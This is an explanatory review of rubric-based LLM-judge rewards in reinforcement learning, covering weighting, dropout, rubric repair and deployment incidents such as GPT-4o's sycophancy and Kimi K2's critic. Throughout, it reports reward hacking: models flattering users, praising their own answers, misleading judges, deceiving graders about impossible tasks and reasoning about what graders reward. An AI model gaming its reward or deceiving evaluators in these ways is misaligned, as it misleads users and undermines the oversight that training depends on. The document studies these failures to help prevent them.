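The formula also gives more weight to criteria with little variance. Among independent criteria, one that 95 per cent of answers meet gets 2.3 times the weight of one that half of them meet. This counteracts the loss of effective weight when scores bunch, but it also amplifies stray errors on criteria that almost every answer meets.

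The method also changes the criteria. A language model writes an initial rubric after seeing eight sample answers. Whenever more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into more specific ones. The method then discards criteria that duplicate others or that favour a weak model's output over a strong model's. On JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

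Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. They also trained two models on everyday user requests, with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, and tested them on BiGGen Bench, a set of varied open-ended tasks, each with specific criteria. The table gives judging accuracy and the trained models' scores, in per cent.

| Rubric | JudgeBench accuracy | Qwen3-4B after training | Llama-3.1-8B after training |
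|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 78.5 | 66.3 |
| From the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 |
| *Chasing the Tail* method | 67.6 | 78.6 | 67.3 |
| Split criteria, equal weights | 70.0 | 81.3 | 68.6 |
| Split criteria, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Split criteria, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 82.8 | 71.1 |

Before training, the models scored 77.9 and 67.0 per cent. The last three rows use the same procedure to write the criteria and differ only in the weights, so they are a fairly clean test of weighting. Adjusting the weights for overlap raised the trained models' scores by 1.5 and 2.5 points compared with equal weights. Splitting the criteria had added about 2 points over a rubric written from sample answers, so in this study the weights mattered about as much as the criteria. However, these differences are small, and the paper's table has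 no measure of variation between runs.

Better rankings of fixed answers again did not guarantee better training, since weights chosen by a language model improved judging accuracy but produced slightly worse models than equal weights. The *Chasing the Tail* method gained less than a point over the untrained models here, but it had made large gains in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. The models, prompts and benchmark differed, so this doesn't refute the earlier result.

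During training, the reward for Qwen3-4B rose by up to 160 per cent with split criteria and by 10 to 20 per cent with the older methods. These figures can't be compared directly, because each method defines its own reward. A stricter rubric gives lower scores at the start, which leaves room for a larger percentage increase. The experiments also used Dr. GRPO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so scaling up all the score differences in a group also makes the update larger.

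### Vetoes, saturation and separate normalisation

Any weighted sum allows good communication to make up for poor reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted average is not the best way to combine criteria and leave alternatives to later work. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses two alternatives. The first is a veto, which cancels the reward for an answer that fails a critical requirement, however well it does otherwise. OG-Rank, a ranking model, also uses a veto. The second, saturation-aware aggregation, gives less credit for further improvement on a dimension once its score is high, so the model has more to gain from improving its weaker dimensions.

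In the scheme with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a veto might set the reward to 0 whenever the reasoning score is below 5. Suppose the veto applies to one of four answers and the others have rewards of 8.8, 9.0 and 9.2. Under GRPO, the vetoed answer gets an advantage of −1.73, and the other three get between 0.53 and 0.63. The veto discourages the bad answer, but it also means the small differences among the good ones have little effect.

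A veto works only if the judge gives the failure a low score. In the earlier example with four answers, the judge gave 9 for reasoning to an answer that deserved 5, so a veto on reasoning below 6 would have missed it. Saturation would not have helped much either. If communication scores above 8 earned no extra credit, the answer with the worst reasoning would still share first place. If credit stopped at 6, all four answers would tie and the model would learn nothing from the group. That would be better than learning the wrong thing, but neither method can recover differences in reasoning that the judge's scores don't reflect.

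*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each dimension within the group before adding them. GRPO adds the dimensions first and then normalises the total, so dimensions with widely spread scores dominate. In the earlier example of independent scores with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, reasoning had an effective weight of only 8 per cent under GRPO. Under GDPO, the effective weights of reasoning, instruction-following and communication would be about 66, 24 and 11 per cent, much closer to the intended order of importance.

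However, GDPO also magnifies noise in a compressed dimension. Suppose the judge gives three of four answers 9 for reasoning and, by chance, gives the fourth a 10. The normalised scores are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth. If the communication scores are 6, 7, 8 and 9, their normalised values run from −1.34 to +1.34. With weights of 0.5 for reasoning and 0.2 for communication, the accidental point adds 1.15 to the weighted total, while going from the lowest to the highest communication score adds 0.54. In the ordinary weighted sum, these differences would be 0.5 and 0.6. GDPO therefore helps when the remaining differences in a compressed dimension are real, and makes the update worse when they are mostly errors.

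If the judge gives every answer the same reasoning score, GDPO has no differences to magnify, and the communication score still determines the ranking. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that GDPO aims to preserve distinctions in the reward signal and does not target reward hacking.

### Dropping criteria at random

A criterion that appears in the reward at every step gives the model a stable target to exploit, so Yang and colleagues left out a different random selection of criteria at each step. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO on medical or science prompts from RubricHub, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, the models answered questions from a benchmark with different rubrics, either HealthBench's hard subset or ResearchQA. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another developer, graded these answers, and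 Claude's scores served as the gold reward.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

With dropout, the training code removes a fraction f of the criteria at each step but always keeps at least three. All answers in a group face the same selection, so their rewards remain comparable. Suppose the code drops each criterion independently with probability f. Before normalisation, an answer's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, which makes no difference once GRPO rescales the rewards. The variance of the lead is

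f(1 − f) × Σₖ wₖ²δₖ²

where δₖ is the answer's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. Take two answers that each lead their group by 0.4, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria that contribute 0.1 each. With f = 0.5, both leads average 0.2, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for the first answer and 0.1 for the second. An answer that relies on one criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

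When a group's scores are bunched together, dropout also makes updates from a stray deduction less frequent, but not smaller. If the answers differ on only one criterion, dropping half the criteria removes that difference about half the time, and the tied group produces no update. When the criterion remains, GRPO magnifies the difference as usual.

The next table gives average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, in per cent.

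| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline in the gold score. In medicine, the largest model's best gold score was 31.2 per cent without dropout and 31.5 per cent with half the criteria dropped, so a developer who could stop at the right moment would gain almost nothing from dropout. The difference was larger in science (67.5 against 69.8 per cent), but even with dropout the score fell by 16 points after its peak. A slower decline is still valuable for developers who can't afford to use a strong judge to decide when to stop.

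The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one run, the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 per cent the first time and 23.1 the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science results are more convincing because dropout helped in all six comparisons, by 2 to 7 points.

Dropout reduced the loss of quality even though it didn't stop scores from bunching near the maximum. Late in training, the average reward on the full rubric was about 98 per cent of the maximum in all the 8-billion-parameter medical runs with 30 or 50 per cent dropout, and in the run without it. The rubric's shortcuts had evidently harmed the substance of the ordinary run's answers more than their style. At step 600, the model trained with half the criteria dropped met 44.0 per cent of the context-awareness criteria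 in medicine, compared with 31.3 per cent without dropout, but the two models met nearly the same share of the communication criteria (35.9 and 35.4 per cent).

Dropout is less effective when two criteria check the same thing, because it often leaves one in place. If the code drops each with probability 0.5, it removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This improved the gold score over ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and all three sizes. However, the largest gain comes from medical runs that the team had repeated. In the earlier pair of runs, the grouped version scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

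Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered everything that mattered. The team also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. The POW3R run scored 27.0 per cent in medicine, 1.2 points below the run with unchanged weights, and GPT-4o-mini credited more criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected. Yang and colleagues suspect that the criteria with the most variation are often those the model is just starting to exploit. They ran the method only once and without the original's smoothing over time, so the result is weak evidence against POW3R itself. But it suggests that weighting criteria by how well they separate answers can backfire if the judge is unreliable.

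### Adapting the rubric to the model's mistakes

A criterion can't separate answers if the judge credits it whether or not they meet it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that two judges' verdicts depended surprisingly little on whether the required content was there. It used 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion during training. When GPT-5.5 deleted everything that satisfied the criterion but kept the generic statements around it, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 per cent.

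In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. An answer with 0.9 for satisfaction, 0.8 for support and 0.1 for content gets 0.1, so a generous overall impression can't make up for missing content. Unsupported claims elsewhere in the answer limit the total, and irrelevance or padding reduces it. A small language model also answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the trained model's answer, and its success provides a second reward that is hard to earn without stating the relevant facts.

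The weights change between stages of training. Criteria of similar importance form groups, and the weight of group g is its starting weight times exp(τ_g). After each stage,

τ_g ← τ_g + η(L_g − L̄)

where L_g is the rate at which the model fails the group's criteria, L̄ is the average over groups, and η controls the size of the change. With η = 1, a group that the model fails 60 per cent of the time, when the average is 40 per cent, gains 22 per cent in weight. Limits on the changes keep minor criteria from overtaking essential ones. The procedure also rewrites vague criteria, but accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on separate cases and keeps the original meaning.

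MetaRubric improved accuracy on PubMedQA by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over GRPO with an unchanging judge, depending on the model. Scores on the hard part of HealthBench rose by 2.5 to 3.2 points. PubMedQA questions have known answers, so a better score there can't come merely from pleasing a judge. But the method changes how criteria are scored, the weights, the rubric's wording and the training prompts, and it adds a second reward, so we can't tell from the overall gain how much the changing weights contributed.

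### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes in the rubric before training. A language model writes an answer meant to earn full marks despite a serious defect. If the verifier gives it full marks and a separate quality check confirms the defect, the model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a review finds that the valid criteria remain. The procedure stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

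In one of the paper's examples, a rubric gives full marks to an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the continent. This repair targets the more dangerous kind of ceiling in the plateau calculation, where poor answers score about as high as good ones.

The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences, weighting all criteria equally. Average accuracy was 77.1 per cent, compared with 74.0 for the *Chasing the Tail* method, 72.1 for split criteria with equal weights and 70.1 for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Searching for loopholes without writing answers to exploit them gave 71.7 per cent, and writing answers without trying to exploit the rubric gave 72.8, so most of the gain came from combining the two. In training, the method gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings across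 three models.

An attack counts only if the flawed answer gets full marks. Under GRPO, a flawed answer needs only to beat the others in its group to be reinforced, so the procedure may miss a loophole that scores 0.95 when honest answers score 0.9. The same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fills every role except verifier, so the attacker and the quality judge may miss the same defects.

### What the comparisons isolate

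None of these training experiments varies the spread of high scores while keeping the judge's ranking the same. A team could do this by training twice with a judge that uses the whole scale, once with its scores unchanged and once with every score above a threshold recorded as the same number. For weights, the comparison by Shen and colleagues and the test of POW3R come closest to a controlled experiment.

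| Study | What changed | What improved | Who or what judged it | Does it isolate compression or weighting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Criteria refined with very good answers | Health win rate from 21.7% to 34.4%, finance from 37.2% to 49.6%; later decline | GPT-4.1, which also wrote the rubrics; HealthBench criteria | No; points to compression, but content and weights changed too |
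| Gunjal and colleagues | One overall rating instead of a weighted sum | Best overall results | GPT-4o-mini with physicians' criteria; multiple-choice answers | No; scale and judging method changed too |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Importance labels removed | No clear change (37.2% to 38.8%) | HealthBench criteria | Mostly weighting |
| Shen and colleagues | Weights adjusted for overlap | 1.5 and 2.5 points over equal weights | BiGGen Bench criteria | Weighting, without repeated runs |
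| Yang and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*) | Random criteria left out at each step | Up to 7 points late in training; peaks changed little | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with benchmark rubrics | Neither; tests reliance on a fixed rubric |
| Yang and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*) | More weight on criteria that vary (POW3R) | Nothing; 1.2 points worse | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with benchmark rubrics | Weighting, in a single run |
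| Fan and Yoon | Stricter credit, changing weights, revised criteria, second reward | 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA | Known answers | No |
| Yang and colleagues (*Rubric Armor*) | Criteria added to catch flawed answers with full marks | 3.1 points in preference accuracy; best in 13 of 15 training settings | Known preferences; downstream benchmarks | No; targets poor answers at the ceiling, but adds content |

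## Reports from deployed systems

The training experiments so far used models that researchers built to study, not to release. For models that the public uses, most of the evidence comes from the developers, who choose what to disclose. OpenAI and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, have described rewards for judged quality and admitted problems with them. Their descriptions include no weights, score distributions, or comparisons between runs that differ in only one part of the reward.

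### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

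A few days later, OpenAI gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its reinforcement learning combines reward signals from several sources. In choosing them, the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its Model Spec and liked by users. It says the set of signals and their relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users never see the answers written during training, so another model presumably predicted their reactions. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new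 signal probably amplified the shift towards them.

In a weighted sum, a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another, so adding a new reward term can weaken the effect of an existing one without changing it. In a hypothetical example, a flattering answer scores 0.10 lower than a frank one on the primary signal. A new feedback signal with a weight of 0.2 scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher, which adds 0.12, so its total is now 0.02 higher than the frank answer's. If the answers in a GRPO group differ only in this respect, training will reinforce flattery as strongly as it previously discouraged it.

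The incident therefore concerns the mixture of rewards. It is not a documented case of an LLM judge with compressed scores, because OpenAI does not say that a judge produced the primary signal or that its scores were bunched. If they were, a weak feedback signal would have been enough to outweigh them. But a strong feedback signal could also have outweighed well-spread scores, and outsiders can't tell which happened without the weights and some scores from individual groups. The role of the feedback signal is also uncertain, since OpenAI calls its assessment early and has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

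Several checks before the launch missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment tracked sycophancy. Expert testers were not explicitly told to look for it, although some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they shared a weakness with the new reward, since a model can do well on both by flattering users. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

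Afterwards, the company promised to block launches over problems such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the metrics look good. It also started adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, promised to take hands-on testing more seriously, and planned an opt-in trial phase before some launches so that users could give feedback.

OpenAI also changed its training. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal for GPT-5. In an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. Naming the unwanted behaviour in the reward seems to have helped, and the rubrics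 in Mahmoud and colleagues' study mostly failed to do this. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the new signal. OpenAI also doesn't say who or what assigned the scores. If the same judge scored the answers in training and in the tests, part of the improvement may come from learning what that judge accepts.

### A reward for a nerdy personality

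A more trivial incident shows more clearly how a reward ranked answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained with a separate reward signal. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

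To find the cause, OpenAI compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Although this reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples reinforced the habit, and it found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5's training had started before the company found the cause.

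The incident resembles the experiments of Wang, Hao and colleagues, who added a bonus for certain words to a judge's score, except that nobody intended this bias. Playful answers presumably earned high scores, some of them mentioned goblins, and the model learned the word along with the style. OpenAI does not say whether an LLM judge produced the Nerdy scores. The 76.2 per cent figure measures how often the reward favoured creatures but not by how much, so the preference could have been large, or the training algorithm could have magnified a slight one. OpenAI describes the result as a quirk and reports no loss of accuracy or usefulness.

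### Kimi K2's judgements of its own answers

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from 2025, learned partly from its own rubric-based judgements. Mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable results had separate rewards. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, K2 wrote several answers, and a critic version of the same model compared them in pairs and ranked them. The critic had first trained on preference data. It applied three core rubrics, which Moonshot describes as the fundamental values of its assistant:

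- Clarity and relevance: the answer meets the user's need without unnecessary detail or long lists, and gives one definite answer when the user expects a choice.
- Conversational fluency and engagement: the answer contributes to a natural dialogue, with relevant observations, an occasional follow-up question and a suitable tone.
- Objective and grounded interaction: the answer deals with the substance of the request and avoids flattery and remarks about the question itself.

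Moonshot added two rules against reward hacking. An answer must not open with a compliment to the user or the question, and it must not contain a sentence explaining why it is good or how it fulfilled the request. The second rule targets behaviour much like the self-praise that did the most damage in experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

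These rubrics have no fixed weights. Some can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the rest against its own "internal priors", which makes the aggregation implicit. The three core rubrics, which are permanent, mostly concern communication, and none of them scores reasoning or factual accuracy. The critic may still take these into account, and the staff-written rubrics may cover them.

Moonshot acknowledges that the scheme may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. According to Moonshot, the rules against gaming penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "this may not be accurate", and the clarity rubric rewards a single decisive answer. As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. Neither of the two rules against gaming mentions hedging as published, so Moonshot may have shortened them, or the critic may apply them more broadly than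 their wording requires. Moonshot does not estimate the size of the effect.

Like the penalty on copied text, a ban on self-assessment can have side effects. It stops the model from praising its own work, but it can also discourage the model from saying "I might be wrong," which is a self-assessment too. Moonshot says future versions may take calibrated uncertainty into account, which means rewarding a model for expressing only as much confidence as is justified.

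During training, Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, so that its standards would keep pace with the model. This could help the critic recognise faulty reasoning, but it is less likely to correct a taste for confident prose, because checking a calculation doesn't show whether an essay should have expressed more doubt. Moonshot also cut off and penalised answers that exceeded a length budget for their type of task, which makes it harder to gain reward by padding.

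K2's critic ranked answers by comparing them in pairs, so it didn't have to give every good answer a 9 out of 10. K2's training algorithm also subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so it doesn't by itself magnify small differences. But ranking can still magnify them. If the training code gives the best of eight answers 1, the worst 0 and the others evenly spaced values in between, eight nearly identical answers produce as large an update as eight very different ones. In describing the critic, Moonshot doesn't explain how rankings become rewards. Rewards that can't bunch at the top can still be over-optimised, as Liu, Yu and colleagues found with their pairwise judge.

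Moonshot reported that the finished K2 model ranked fifth overall in July 2025 on a public leaderboard based on people's blind votes, with more than 3,000 votes received. It also reported that K2 scored 85.0 per cent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, which uses an LLM judge. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.6 per cent on that benchmark by misleading the judge, so the human votes are better evidence that K2 had not merely learned to please a judge, although voters may also like confident answers.

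### From one rubric to several

In its next major version, Moonshot extended this approach from conversation to coding, search and producing documents and other artefacts. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes judges that assess helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, visual quality and strict instruction-following on a finer scale than pass or fail. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics, suited to different types of task, to limit reward hacking and reliance on any single standard. The description of these judges includes no test of whether the extra rubrics reduced reward hacking.

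The judges' rewards are added to rewards for verified results. If every program in a group passes its tests, the judge's scores alone determine which ones training reinforces, whatever the nominal weight of correctness. This does no harm if the tests are thorough, because the programs are equally correct and the judge can favor the clearest. But if the tests miss a serious bug, a tidy program with the bug can score higher than a less tidy one without it.

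Moonshot also varied how much brevity counts during training. Its method, Toggle, alternates between a phase in which answers can be as long as the general limit allows and one in which answers over a tighter budget get no reward. The tighter budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough, whereas a fixed length penalty would have applied from the start, even to problems that the model still needed long attempts to solve. *Kimi K2.5* reports that Toggle shortened the answers of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, by 25 to 30 per cent with little effect on benchmark results. The test used tasks with known answers, so it is only indirect evidence for rewards from an LLM judge.

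### What developers disclose about judges

OpenAI has reported scores from LLM graders nearing the maximum, though in a safety evaluation. The graders check whether a model's answers to forbidden requests break the company's policies. By August 2025, recent models did almost perfectly on the standard set of requests, and OpenAI said in the *GPT-5 System Card* that the set no longer gave a useful signal of small improvements. It introduced a harder set with longer conversations and expected lower scores on it. A harder set helps if the old requests had become too easy, but it does less to correct for a lenient grader.

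OpenAI also checked the accuracy of another grader, which looks for factual errors in answers. Human reviewers agreed with it on 75 per cent of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did. OpenAI used this grader to evaluate finished models and doesn't describe it as a source of training rewards.

DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a research judge that writes its own principles for each request and then assesses the answers against them. In discussing one failure, the researchers say that the judge could not assess up-to-date information accurately and that the weights of its principles might not have been balanced. Letting a judge choose the principles for each request therefore doesn't guarantee that it will weight them sensibly.

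OpenAI warns that reinforcement learning may teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because a successful attempt earns a high reward. To counter this, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. In one test, which asked about images that the testers had removed, GPT-5 gave deceptive answers to 9 per cent of the questions, compared with 87 per cent for the earlier model o3.

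More recent models sometimes reason explicitly about their graders. On its Alignment Blog, OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reasoned about what the grader would reward without being prompted to. It cites evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and of its own GPT-5.6. Such a model might find a judge's weaknesses faster than the Llama model that needed hundreds of training steps of trial and error. Reasoning about the grader need not make answers worse, because a good rubric rewards what the user needs. But if the rubric penalises hedging, this reasoning could lead a model to leave out doubts that the user should hear.
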